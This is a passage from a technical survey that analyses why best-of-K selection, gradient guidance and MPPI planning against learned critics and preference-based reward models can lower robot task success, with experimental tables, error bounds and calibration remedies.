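$$\bar Q(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(s,a)-0.5\,\operatorname{sd}_j Q_j(s,a).$$

The training target uses the chunk that the policy actually executed next, not the highest-scoring one, which avoids the upward bias described earlier.

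The table gives success rates in per cent. QGF adds the critic's gradient, evaluated at the predicted action, to each flow step.

| | Policy alone | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | QGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | 75.4 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 76.0 |
| **Object** | 83.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.6 |
| **Spatial** | 75.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 76.0 |
| **LIBERO-10** | 65.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.8 |

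Meanwhile, the critic gave its choices higher scores as the number of candidates increased. On Goal, the gap between the winning score and the average candidate's score grew from 0.224 with 4 candidates to 0.344 with 8 and 0.446 with 16. The other suites show the same pattern, which Kim and colleagues call a characteristic signature of over-optimisation.

The growth of the gap is little evidence by itself of how good the critic is. With normally distributed scores, the gap would grow by 72% from 4 to 16 candidates however good the critic was, and in the four suites it grew by 58% to 99%. The size of the gap is more suspicious. If a success earns a reward of 1, all true values lie between 0 and 1, so the critic rated one second of motion almost half of that range above the average candidate.

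### Too many failures for a few fatal chunks

Kim and colleagues argue that sampling more candidates favours rare ones that the critic overrates, because the critic is reliable only where its limited training data cover the actions well. Their results for each condition can test the simplest version of this idea, which is that a few action chunks make the task fail and the critic picks them.

Suppose an episode fails only if the robot executes a fatal chunk. Suppose also that each sampled chunk at decision $t$ is fatal with probability $p_t$, independently of the others, and that harmless chunks do not change the later risks. The policy's success rate is then $s=\prod_t(1-p_t)$. The worst possible selector picks a fatal chunk whenever the set contains one, so it survives a decision only if all $K$ candidates are harmless. Its success rate is

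$$\prod_t(1-p_t)^K=s^K .$$

| | Policy alone, $s$ | Worst possible selector, $s^4$ | Measured, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original scene** | 97.2% | 89% | 8.2% |
| **Reworded instruction** | 97.2% | 89% | 6.5% |
| **Different-looking objects** | 83.5% | 49% | 2.0% |
| **Changed background** | 74.0% | 30% | 3.8% |
| **Moved objects** | 23.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

In the original scene, even the worst selector would have succeeded in about 357 of the 400 episodes, but best-of-4 succeeded in about 33. Only the moved-objects condition fits the model. Differences between tasks cannot explain the gap, because the average of $s^4$ over several tasks is at least the fourth power of the average $s$.

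A related bound holds without assuming fatal chunks. Best-of-4 makes any chunk at most four times as likely as it is under the policy. If the critic chose only the first chunk of an episode in the original scene and the policy chose the rest, the failure rate could rise from 2.8% to at most about 11%. Best-of-4 failed in almost 92% of episodes, so most of the increase must come from later choices or a bug in the code.

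Rare chunks alone are also an unlikely cause. Best-of-four sampling can select from the rarest 5% of the policy's samples in at most 19% of decisions. Without search, the policy executes such chunks in 5% of its decisions and still succeeds in 97% of episodes in the original scene, so few of them can make an episode fail.

### How small preferences can add up

Best-of-4 makes a single chunk at most four times as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of four chunks up to 256 times as likely. A critic with a consistent preference can therefore produce behaviour that the policy alone would almost never show.

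Suppose a quarter of the sampled chunks push the arm slightly to the left, and the robot fails if it executes four of these in a row. Over 15 decisions, the policy alone succeeds in 96% of episodes. If the critic picks a leftward chunk whenever one is available, success falls to 75% with two candidates, 22% with four and 0.5% with eight. No single chunk causes failure, yet success collapses about as quickly as it did with MolmoAct2.

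In the original scene, best-of-4 lowered success by 89 percentage points. By the performance difference lemma from earlier, the advantages of its choices must add up to that loss over an episode. If the program worked correctly, the critic's choices were therefore worse on average than random draws from the same candidates, at least in the states that best-of-4 reached. Errors unrelated to true value could not have made them worse than random on average.

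One possible cause is that the critics learned to recognise the end of a task. In a recorded success, the robot typically opens its gripper shortly before the reward arrives. A critic might therefore score opening the gripper highly at any time, and favour candidates that let go slightly too early. Nobody has tested this on MolmoAct2.

The policy may also recover poorly from the states that these choices lead to. Its 23% success rate with moved objects suggests that it depends heavily on familiar positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that other policies reached for an object's usual place even when the object was no longer there. If MolmoAct2 behaves similarly, it could have trouble correcting a gradual drift of the arm. The robot would then also reach states that the critic's training data do not cover, where Kim and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible.

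### The same method on other policies

Best-of-K did no comparable damage to SmolVLA on the standard LIBERO tasks. With the best $K$ for each suite, the success rate went from 76.6% to 78.0% on Goal, from 89.6% to 90.6% on Object and from 71.6% to 71.2% on Spatial, and stayed at 33.6% on LIBERO-10. With 500 episodes per suite, changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

SmolVLA's critics had the same design as MolmoAct2's and scored the same number of actions. SmolVLA generates 50 actions at a time, but like MolmoAct2 it executed only ten before taking a new observation. The length of commitment therefore cannot explain the contrast between the two policies, although longer commitments generally make a bad choice more harmful. A third policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, executed all 50 actions of each chunk in simulated kitchen tasks, and best-of-K raised its success from 44.0% to 45.6%. The altered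 scenes do not explain the contrast either, since MolmoAct2 also collapsed in the original scene.

SmolVLA failed in about a third of its episodes and $\pi_{0.5}$ in more than half, but MolmoAct2 failed in only 2.8% of episodes in the original scene. If MolmoAct2's critics were trained on that scene, 100 recorded episodes would contain about three failures. A critic could then predict returns well from the task's progress alone and learn almost nothing about which chunks cause failure. This is a guess, because Kim and colleagues do not report how many of the training episodes failed or which conditions the episodes came from.

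Another comparison in their paper suggests that the MolmoAct2 critics gave worse guidance. QAM, a method that fine-tunes the policy using the critic's gradient, raised SmolVLA's average success from 68% to 73% but lowered MolmoAct2's from 75% to 56%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of training such a large model with a limited budget. Poor critics could also have contributed, since both methods that performed badly used the critic to change the policy's behaviour substantially.

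This critic design can work well with best-of-K. Kim and colleagues took it from *QPILOTS* (Ruan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used it with $\pi_{0.5}$ on six other LIBERO tasks, again with ten-action chunks. Best-of-5 improved success on all six tasks, raising the average from 26% to 40%. On one task, success rose from 19.2% for the policy alone to 36.4% with 5 candidates, 41.4% with 10 and 45.5% with 20.

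These critics learned online, over 500,000 steps, so new data could correct their overestimates. The starting policy also failed often, which gave the critics many bad outcomes to learn from. The two experiments used different policies and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of online data. They do show that ten-action chunks and sets of 20 candidates do not always cause a collapse.

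### Recognising success is easier than ranking actions

Kim and colleagues checked their critics on 1,200 episodes from the standard LIBERO suites. The critics gave successful episodes higher values than failed ones, and the values rose as the robot made progress. The main experiments on those suites used SmolVLA, so the check may not cover the MolmoAct2 critics.

A critic could pass this check even if its score did not depend on the proposed action, because late in an episode the camera image shows whether the cup is already on the shelf. Best-of-K depends on how the score varies with the action, but real recordings rarely show what two different action chunks would do from the same state.

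In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for SmolVLA on a real robot and tested it on 40 new episodes of putting a bottle in a box. The chance that a successful episode scored higher than a failed one was 97% overall. It was only 66% near the start of an episode and almost 100% near the end, when the images largely reveal the outcome.

They also tested whether the critic responds to the action. Replacing a chunk with one from the same stage of another episode typically changed the score by nine times the range among four of the policy's own candidates, and a chunk from a different stage changed it by 24 times that range. The critic clearly responds to actions, but the test measures only the size of the change, not whether better chunks score higher. The candidates that best-of-K has to rank also differ from each other much less than these replacements differ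 from the original chunks. The strong response to a chunk's stage makes it more plausible that a critic could reward actions that belong later in the task.

### Why the ensemble penalty did not help

The MolmoAct2 critics already penalised disagreement among their ten networks by subtracting half a standard deviation, and the score gaps of 0.224 to 0.446 on Goal remained after that penalty. The penalty changes the ranking only if the networks disagree much more about the overrated chunk than about the alternatives.

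If a bad chunk's average value is 0.20 higher than a good chunk's, the penalty ranks the good chunk first only when the bad chunk's standard deviation is more than 0.40 higher. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, a standard deviation cannot exceed 0.50, so the penalty can correct a large shared error only when the networks disagree almost as much as possible.

Ten networks that learn from the same episodes are likely to share many errors. GEM's disagreement penalty alone likewise failed to prevent a collapse on Maze2D. A larger penalty weight might have helped MolmoAct2, but Kim and colleagues report only one.

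### Why guidance did little damage

Kim and colleagues say that guidance avoided collapse because its corrections are local and stay where the critic has enough data. Yang and colleagues measured such corrections with SmolVLA. On three tasks, guidance typically moved a chunk by 3% to 5% of the distance between two of the policy's samples. Best-of-K can replace the chunk with a different sample, a change 20 to 40 times as large.

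These measurements may not carry over to MolmoAct2. Yang and colleagues capped the size of the gradient, whereas Kim and colleagues scaled the push relative to the flow's velocity, with QGF strengths between 0.25 and 2. A push of that relative size isn't necessarily small, and Kim and colleagues do not report how far the guided chunks ended up from the unguided ones. Later flow steps may also have moved the chunks back towards ordinary behaviour.

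Guidance can do harm even when it changes the actions only slightly. When Yang and colleagues removed the camera images from the critic's input, guidance lowered success on two tasks by 21 percentage points compared with the unguided policy. With the full critic, it raised success by 20 points. The MolmoAct2 critics' gradients were evidently less misleading than those of the critic without images, at least at the strengths used.

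However, gradient guidance did not help much in simulation either. Averaged over the four suites, QGF raised success from 75.0% to 76.1%, and Adjoint Guidance Flow to 76.2%. Kim and colleagues chose the guidance strengths using these same results. When they left the test task out of that choice, the averages were 75.8% for QGF and 75.3% for Adjoint Guidance Flow. On two suites, QGF did best at the weakest strength they tried. They do not report MolmoAct2's success rates at each strength, so stronger guidance might also have caused a collapse.

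The benefit was larger on a real robot. Over 75 paired episodes, Adjoint Guidance Flow raised the success rate of a retrained MolmoAct2 from 67% to 84%, while QGF reached 68%. The unguided policy failed in a third of these episodes, so the critics probably had more failures to learn from than in the original LIBERO scene. Kim and colleagues did not test best-of-K on the robot.

### Tests that would identify the cause

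Kim and colleagues checked for several mistakes that could have caused the collapse. They found that best-of-K used the right critic and the same pessimistic score as guidance, picked the highest score rather than the lowest, and drew its candidates independently. These checks make a simple programming error less likely, but they do not show that the program executed the candidates correctly. Fang and colleagues explain that MolmoAct2 speeds up sampling by reusing stored calculations and replaying a fixed sequence of operations on the graphics processor. Drawing four candidates may therefore use different code from drawing one.

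The paper reports none of the following controls:

| Control | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| **Execute a random one of the four candidates** | Success should match the policy alone, at about 97% in the original scene. A much lower rate would reveal a fault in drawing or executing candidates. |
| **Execute the lowest-scoring candidate** | If this did far better than the highest-scoring one, the critic's ranking would be systematically wrong. If both collapsed, the cause could be a fault or the harm from any consistent preference. |
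| **Choose the best of two** | Independent fatal chunks would leave success at 94% or more in the original scene. A much lower rate would point to harm that builds up, provided the random control worked. |
| **Measure how often the chosen chunk is off-support** | A rate well above that of random candidates, already early in the episode, would support Kim and colleagues' explanation. A rise only later would suggest that earlier choices had led the robot into unfamiliar states. |

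The random-choice test should come first, because the other results mean little if the program is faulty. It needs no new training, and 400 episodes in the original scene would be more than enough to distinguish a success rate near 97% from one near 8%.

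## Planners that search against a reward learned from human preferences

Kim and colleagues did not test MolmoAct2 with a perfect critic, so their results cannot separate the effects of the critics' errors from other drawbacks of searching. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compared planning in simulation using the true reward with planning using a reward learned from judgements about which of two movements was better. On four of five tasks, searching harder for high learned reward lowered the true return, and the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

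### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two movements is better than to write a formula for a good one. In preference learning, a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A network $\hat r(s,a)$ then learns a reward for each step. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the sums of predicted rewards over clips A and B, the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability that the person prefers A as

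$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}} .$$

A difference of 1 means a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the predicted probabilities match the choices.

A controller can then search for plans with a high predicted reward. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind directly as the controller's objective. The reward model serves as the critic, except that it sums rewards only over the length of the plan and leaves out any that come later.

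### How MPPI searches

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) is a planning method that Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Bakshi and Bose's version works as follows:

1. Simulate the cloned policy for 20 steps from the current state, which gives a plan of 20 actions.
2. Make $K=256$ variations of this plan by adding Gaussian noise to every action.
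3. Simulate each variation and add up the predicted rewards, which gives its score $S_i$.
4. Give each variation the weight $p_i=e^{S_i/\lambda}\big/\sum_j e^{S_j/\lambda}$.
5. Average the plans with these weights, execute the first action of the average, and start again from the new state.

The temperature $\lambda$ sets the search pressure. If three plans score 2, 1 and 0, their weights at $\lambda=3$ are 45%, 32% and 23%. At $\lambda=0.01$, the first plan gets almost all the weight, and MPPI becomes best-of-K over plans. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda=3$ gentle search and $\lambda=0.01$ hard search. With a very large $\lambda$, all plans count equally, which amounts to no search.

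MPPI uses the same weights as the weighted random choice described earlier, with $\alpha=1/\lambda$, but executes the weighted average of the plans instead of drawing one. This works well if the good plans resemble each other. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, warns that averaging can be dangerous otherwise, for instance when some plans pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

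### Five tasks, with the true reward as a control

Two of the tasks are the simulated runners HalfCheetah and Hopper. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each, and their choices matched the true ranking in 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. In the other three tasks, from the Meta-World collection, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For these tasks, a program compared up to 2,000 pairs with some deliberate noise and matched the true ranking in 86–88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true returns.

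The planner used the true simulator to predict where each plan would lead, so errors in predicting motion cannot explain a failure. The table gives average true returns.

| | Cloned policy | No search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah** | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| **Hopper** | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
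| **Drawer, 500 synthetic labels** | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| **Drawer, 300 human labels** | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| **Plate, 500 synthetic labels** | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The drawer results are the clearest. The cloned policy and hard search against the true reward each opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and the search earned a higher return. When the reward was learned from synthetic labels, hard search failed to open the drawer in 9 of 20 runs. When it was learned from human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, at any temperature of 0.1 or below.

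On HalfCheetah, the drop from 480 to 262 is much larger than the standard errors. Hard search may also be worse than the cloned policy, but this is less certain because the cloned policy's average has a standard error of 114.

Hopper is weak evidence against the learned reward. Searching harder for the true reward also lowered the return, from 575 to 396, because the hopper usually fell over before the episode ended and a 20-step plan is too short to prevent this. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar limit in robot arm tasks. Their planner searched five steps ahead with a perfect simulator, and its success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away.

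On window-open, search helped with every number of labels tried, and hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. More labels made search safe on the drawer, where the return with 2,000 synthetic labels was 899 with gentle search and 948 with hard search. The same number of labels did not make search safe on the plate task, where the return fell from 977 to 319.

Most of these averages come from ten or twenty runs, and ten runs combine five trained reward models with only two starting states. But the drawer result also appeared under other conditions. When a learned model of the motion replaced the simulator, harder search still lowered the return from 842 to 650. When the reward model took camera images as input, hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

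### Best-of-K with the same kind of labels

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-K sampling over single actions. The candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action, and a verifier trained on synthetic comparisons picked one.

| | One noisy action | Best of 16, 500 labels | Cloned action without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drawer** | 755 | 530 | 898 |
| **Plate** | 878 | 375 | 1,111 |

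With 500 labels, selection did worse than a single noisy action for $K \geq 16$, and on the plate task it already did worse at $K=4$. The verifier must therefore have favoured bad actions in at least some states. With 2,000 labels, selection did better than a single noisy action at every $K$.

Even a perfect verifier only restored the return to the level of the cloned action without noise. Good selection in this test mostly undoes the noise used to create the candidates, so the test provides little evidence about whether best-of-K could improve on the cloned policy.

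### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out labelled pairs. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had an accuracy of 0.88. Among the planner's proposals, however, the correlation between the model's scores and the true returns was only 0.07. If both are normally distributed, the model orders about 52% of proposal pairs correctly.

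The two tests use very different pairs. The labelled clips came from runs with added noise ranging from none to a great deal, so one clip was often plainly better. The 256 proposals all start in the same state and are variations of the same plan. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases. The model then orders 88% of pairs correctly if the true returns have a standard deviation of 1, but only 58% if that standard deviation is 0.1.

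The accuracy test can also underestimate a model. The Hopper model's predictions correlated at only 0.08 with the true reward per step in the labelled data, but at 0.66 with the true returns of the planner's proposals.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that, for language models, accuracy on a standard benchmark may mislead if the answers being optimised differ from those in the benchmark. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well language reward models do in best-of-K sampling.

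The human labels show that a dataset can produce an accurate reward model and still lack information the planner needs. One of the authors compared 300 pairs of drawer clips and could not tell which clip was better in 55 of them. Of the other 245 choices, 97.6% agreed with the true ranking. The resulting model had the highest held-out accuracy of all, 0.97, but was the worst for planning.

To find out why, Bakshi and Bose replaced the human choices with the true order. With all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and removing 55 pairs at random gave the same result. When they instead removed the 55 near-tied pairs that the person had been unable to decide, it never opened the drawer, even though the labels on the other 245 were all correct. The person's few mistakes therefore did not cause the failure. The model apparently learned from the near-tied pairs the kind of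 small differences the planner has to judge.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another robot reward model that looked accurate on average but was poor at telling success from one important kind of failure. The robot had to open the middle drawer of several. The model scored a successful attempt above a failed one 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Most other failures were easier to recognise because the robot had achieved little. After training on this reward, the policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of opening only the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

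### What replanning did not repair

The planner saw the new state after every action and could change its plan. To see why this did not save the episode, Bakshi and Bose split each decision's effect on the return into four parts:

$$R-V_0=\sum_t\bigl[\Delta_t-c_t+\alpha_t+\eta_t\bigr].$$

$R$ is the return of the episode and $V_0$ is what the cloned policy would have achieved from the same start. The formula is a version of the return-difference identity discussed earlier, with these terms:

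- $\Delta_t$, the *selection gain*, is the weighted average of the plans' true returns minus their plain average.
- $c_t$ is the cost of adding noise to the cloned policy's plan.
- $\alpha_t$ is the effect of executing an average instead of a single plan.
- $\eta_t$ is the *horizon gap*, the part of the effect that the 20-step returns miss.

Summed over a drawer episode, the selection gains were −151 with the 500 synthetic labels, −373 with the human labels and +632 with the true reward. Other terms also affect the return, which rose by only 192 over the cloned policy with the true reward, so those terms must have lowered it by about 440. Compared with the true reward, the synthetic and human labels gave selection gains that were 783 and 1,005 lower and returns that were 586 and 874 lower, so worse selection is enough to account for the difference in return.

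On the plate task the selection gains stayed positive, so the selected plans were better than average over 20 steps. The loss was in the horizon gap, because executing the plans' first actions and replanning still led to a bad episode.

Bakshi and Bose distinguish two patterns of failure by how the reward model scores the episode that the robot executed. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, harder search raised this score while the true return fell. In one recorded episode, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the data never covered and stayed there. This looks like extremal Goodhart, with the planner steering into states that the reward model overrates.

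On the plate task and with the human labels, harder search lowered the model's score of the executed episode. The planner kept choosing plans that looked good, then dropping them when it planned again. In one episode with the human-label model, the hand made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the drawer handle. Bakshi and Bose compare this with the optimizer's curse. They present both explanations as interpretations and have not tested them separately.

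Engineers could detect this second pattern without knowing the true reward, because the executed episode scores lower under hard search than under gentle search. This check would miss the synthetic-label failures, where the score rises. Going off-support is also not enough to predict failure. On window-open, most states were off-support even without search, and search still helped.

### How much a given error can cost

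Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the damage at a single decision. Let $J_i$ be the true return of plan $i$ and $e_i=S_i-J_i$ the error of its score. Let $w_i=Kp_i$ be its weight relative to an equal share, so that the $w_i$ average 1. The predicted gain from selection, $\hat\Delta$, is the weighted average score minus the plain average. It differs from the true gain $\Delta$ by

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1K\sum_i w_i e_i-\bar e=\frac1K\sum_i (w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e).$$

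The last step is allowed because the $w_i-1$ add up to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\le\sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\frac1K\sum_i(w_i-1)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals. This is the paper's Lemma 1. An error that all proposals share does no harm, because it changes no weights. The bound is exact in the worst case, when each plan is overrated in proportion to its extra weight. For best-of-K, $\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sqrt{K-1}$, or about 16 with 256 plans, so the possible damage grows with $K$ as in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

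If the errors have a spread of at most $\sigma$, the planner is sure to gain at least $\hat\Delta-\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To make this guarantee as large as possible, it has to balance each plan's score against the penalty. Setting the derivatives equal for all plans with positive weight gives straight-line weights of the same form as in inference-time pessimism, with a cut-off $b$ that keeps the average weight at 1:

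$$w_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{S_i-b}{\lambda}\right),\qquad \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sigma .$$

*Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2021) had already described MPPI with such weights. Bakshi and Bose add the condition on the temperature, which the planner can check from its own weights.

Take four plans with scores 3, 1, −1 and −3, whose standard deviation is 2.24.

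| Error spread $\sigma$ | $\lambda$ | Weights of the four plans | Predicted gain | Guaranteed gain | Guaranteed gain of best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 85%, 15%, 0, 0 | 2.71 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 54%, 33%, 13%, 0 | 1.82 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
| 2.24 | No search | 25% each | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |

We can check the rule at $\sigma=2$, where $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 0.816 and $2.45\times0.816=2$. Once the errors vary as much as the scores do, no weighting of the plans can guarantee a gain, and the rule stops the search.

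This threshold can also be expressed through the correlation $\rho$ between the proposals' scores and their true returns. With the true returns in the score's units, $\sigma_e=\sigma_S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a gain can be guaranteed whenever $\rho$ is above zero. At the drawer model's correlation of 0.07, however, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, so the rule would allow almost no search.

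Best-of-256 needs a far better model. With normally distributed scores, the highest is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the guarantee is positive only if $\sigma_e$ is below about 0.18 standard deviations, which requires a correlation above 0.98. This is a worst case, and actual errors are usually less harmful. Bakshi and Bose compared the methods on 2,042 recorded states from 13 settings. Hard search gained more on average than the new rule in ten settings, but in each setting's worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of plan return. When given the true error spread, the new rule lost no return in any state.

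### From one decision to a whole episode

Selection at one decision is guaranteed to do no harm relative to an average noisy proposal if $\sigma$ is at least as large as the true error spread there. This guarantee covers only the term $\Delta_t$ in the sum above, and an average noisy proposal is usually worse than the cloned policy's own plan. On HalfCheetah, the planner without search makes no selection errors, yet its return is 233, compared with 412 for the cloned policy.

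The planner also executes only the first action of an average plan, and a return over 20 steps may miss a later fall. In the experiments, the loss from averaging was small, at most 0.05 standard deviations except on window-open, where it was 0.15. The gap due to the 20-step horizon was sometimes large, as on the plate task.

Lowering $\lambda$ makes the search optimise the learned reward more strongly. This raises the expected true return of a plan drawn from the exponential weights as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated *under those weights*. Over-optimisation starts when the reward model no longer correctly ranks the plans with the most weight, even if it still ranks the full set of proposals well.

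Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed $ad-bd^2$, with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the formula that Gao and colleagues found for language models. Returns peaked near $d=1.2$ on HalfCheetah and $d=1.0$ on Hopper, about the same KL as best-of-10 and best-of-6. With 500 labels, returns on the drawer and plate tasks fell as soon as $d$ rose above zero. At the same $d$, the straight-line and exponential weights gave similar returns, so the new weights help mainly by moving the plan less.

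### Comparing the remedies

The rule needs an estimate of the error spread. The disagreement among five reward models is an obvious candidate, but because of the errors they share, it was too small by a factor of up to 2.8. Bakshi and Bose instead calibrate the rule on the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks 100 pairs of proposals, and $c$ is the share that the reward model orders the same way. For normally distributed values, the correlation is then

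$$\hat\rho=\sin\!\bigl(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\bigr),$$

and the rule uses $\sigma=\sigma_S\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ at every step. If the model agrees on 75 pairs, $\hat\rho$ is 0.71 and $\sigma$ is 71% of the score spread. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner does not search. With 100 pairs, $c$ has a standard error of about 5 points, which near $c=0.5$ means an error of about 0.16 in $\hat\rho$.

The table compares true returns, which were also used to rank the 100 pairs. All methods except the last two use hard search.

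| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloned policy** | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| **No remedy** | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| **χ² weights** | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| **Ensemble mean minus one standard deviation** | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| **χ² weights on the ensemble mean** | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
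| **χ² weights, automatic λ** | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| **χ² weights, λ calibrated on 100 pairs** | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The ensemble penalty helped most on the drawer task with synthetic labels, probably because the five models give different predictions for the unfamiliar states the planner reaches. The penalty had almost no effect with human labels. Switching to χ² weights while keeping $\lambda$ very low did not help on the arm tasks either.

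Calibration was the safest remedy, succeeding in all 50 runs in each of the three arm columns, with five separate sets of calibration pairs. But its returns there were no better than those without search, which were 852 on the drawer task and 1,051 on the plate task. With the human labels, calibration resulted in no search. For these tasks, running the cloned policy directly would have been better than any method in the table. Engineers can use calibration to detect that a reward model is not good enough to search with, but it does not improve the model.

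For the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on movements that the planner had produced while searching with an earlier reward model. Hard search then reached a return of 834, compared with 504 for 500 ordinary labels. Adding the ensemble penalty raised the return to 975 and opened the drawer in all ten runs. That return was higher than the cloned policy's and about as good as the result with 2,000 ordinary labels. The new labels can correct the reward model where the planner exploits it, much as new experience does in online learning, but somebody has to execute or simulate those movements first.

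El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) had already collected comparisons this way in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, pairing a movement from the current learned controller with one from another controller. They also point out that a reward model is always uncertain about nearly identical movements, so another of their methods favours pairs that differ more. This makes better use of a person's time but may leave out some of the close comparisons that a planner needs.

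### When the calibrator makes the same mistakes

A deployed robot has no access to true returns, so a person would have to rank the calibration pairs. Random mistakes by that person make the rule more cautious. If the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the person misranks a random 10%, the measured agreement between them drops to 70% and $\hat\rho$ falls from 0.71 to 0.59.

Mistakes that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the calibration pairs have the opposite effect. They make the estimated error spread too small, so the planner searches too hard. For example, if a person overrates a hand that comes close to the handle without touching it, a reward model trained on that person's labels may do the same. If that person also ranks the calibration pairs, the shared mistake counts as agreement.

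Bakshi and Bose tested this with the human-label drawer model. The planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs when the author who had labelled the model's training data also ranked the 100 pairs. It hardly searched and opened the drawer in all 10 runs when the other author ranked them.

Ties contributed to the failure, as both people called about 70% of the proposal pairs ties. The remaining pairs were probably easier, so the agreement on them was too high to represent all the proposals. After a correction for the share of ties, the first author's rankings also gave 10 successes in 10 runs. Shared bias alone therefore cannot explain the failure, and two people on one task are too few to show how common it is. Using a different person for calibration and correcting for ties both seem sensible precautions.

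### Optimistic planning

Some planners are designed to favour uncertainty. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the model's uncertainty to a plan's score so that the robot tries movements it can learn from. It does this only while people are still supplying labels, and afterwards the robot switches to a learned policy.

Bakshi and Bose tried a similar planner with fixed reward models. It used the cross-entropy method and added one standard deviation of the ensemble to the score as an uncertainty bonus. With the true reward it was the strongest optimiser they tested, but with the learned reward it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. It still failed without the bonus, so the strength of the search matters more here than the bonus does. The result does not count against UBP2's intended use, in which new labels keep arriving.

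### A small case in which more planning hurt

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied the amount of search at a single decision. The task was Push-T, in which a robot must push a T-shaped block into a given position and also finish in the right place itself. The planner's objective was to bring the predicted encoding of the final camera image close to that of a goal image, not to maximise a preference-based reward. A small network, rather than MPPI, improved the plan step by step.

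Chen replayed the first ten commands of an episode and then let the planner improve its next plan 4, 8 or 12 times. Every later plan got 8 improvements. Across 16 test cases, covering eight scenes with two prediction models each, the robot succeeded in 9 cases with 4 improvements, 8 cases with 8 and 7 cases with 12. The two cases that succeeded with 4 improvements but failed with 12 came from the same scene. In one of them, the extra improvements cut the predicted distance to the goal from 19.7 to 10.3, but the robot failed.

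Everything up to that decision was the same, so the experiment shows that a better score at one decision can come before a worse outcome. Two losses and no gains are too few to show how often this happens, and could easily be chance even if the two cases had come from separate scenes. Chen also could not tell whether the cause was a wrong prediction, a misleading measure of distance or the later decisions.

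Larger studies of planners with the same kind of score mostly find that more or better search helps. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested 144 Push-T episodes in which the robot followed a single plan without replanning. Success rose from 12.5% with a small search to 67.4% with a much larger one. After the large search, however, the top-scoring candidate succeeded no more often than a random one from the final set, so the score helped the search find good plans but did not help choose among the final candidates.

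In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes by changing the search while keeping the same prediction models, score and number of simulated plans. The new planner chose one action for every five steps and held it, which suited models trained on blocks of five actions. In further tests with other planners, the change significantly lowered success only once, on Push-T with a planner that executed a single sampled plan. There, 35.4% of the five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% when the cross-entropy method chose the plan.
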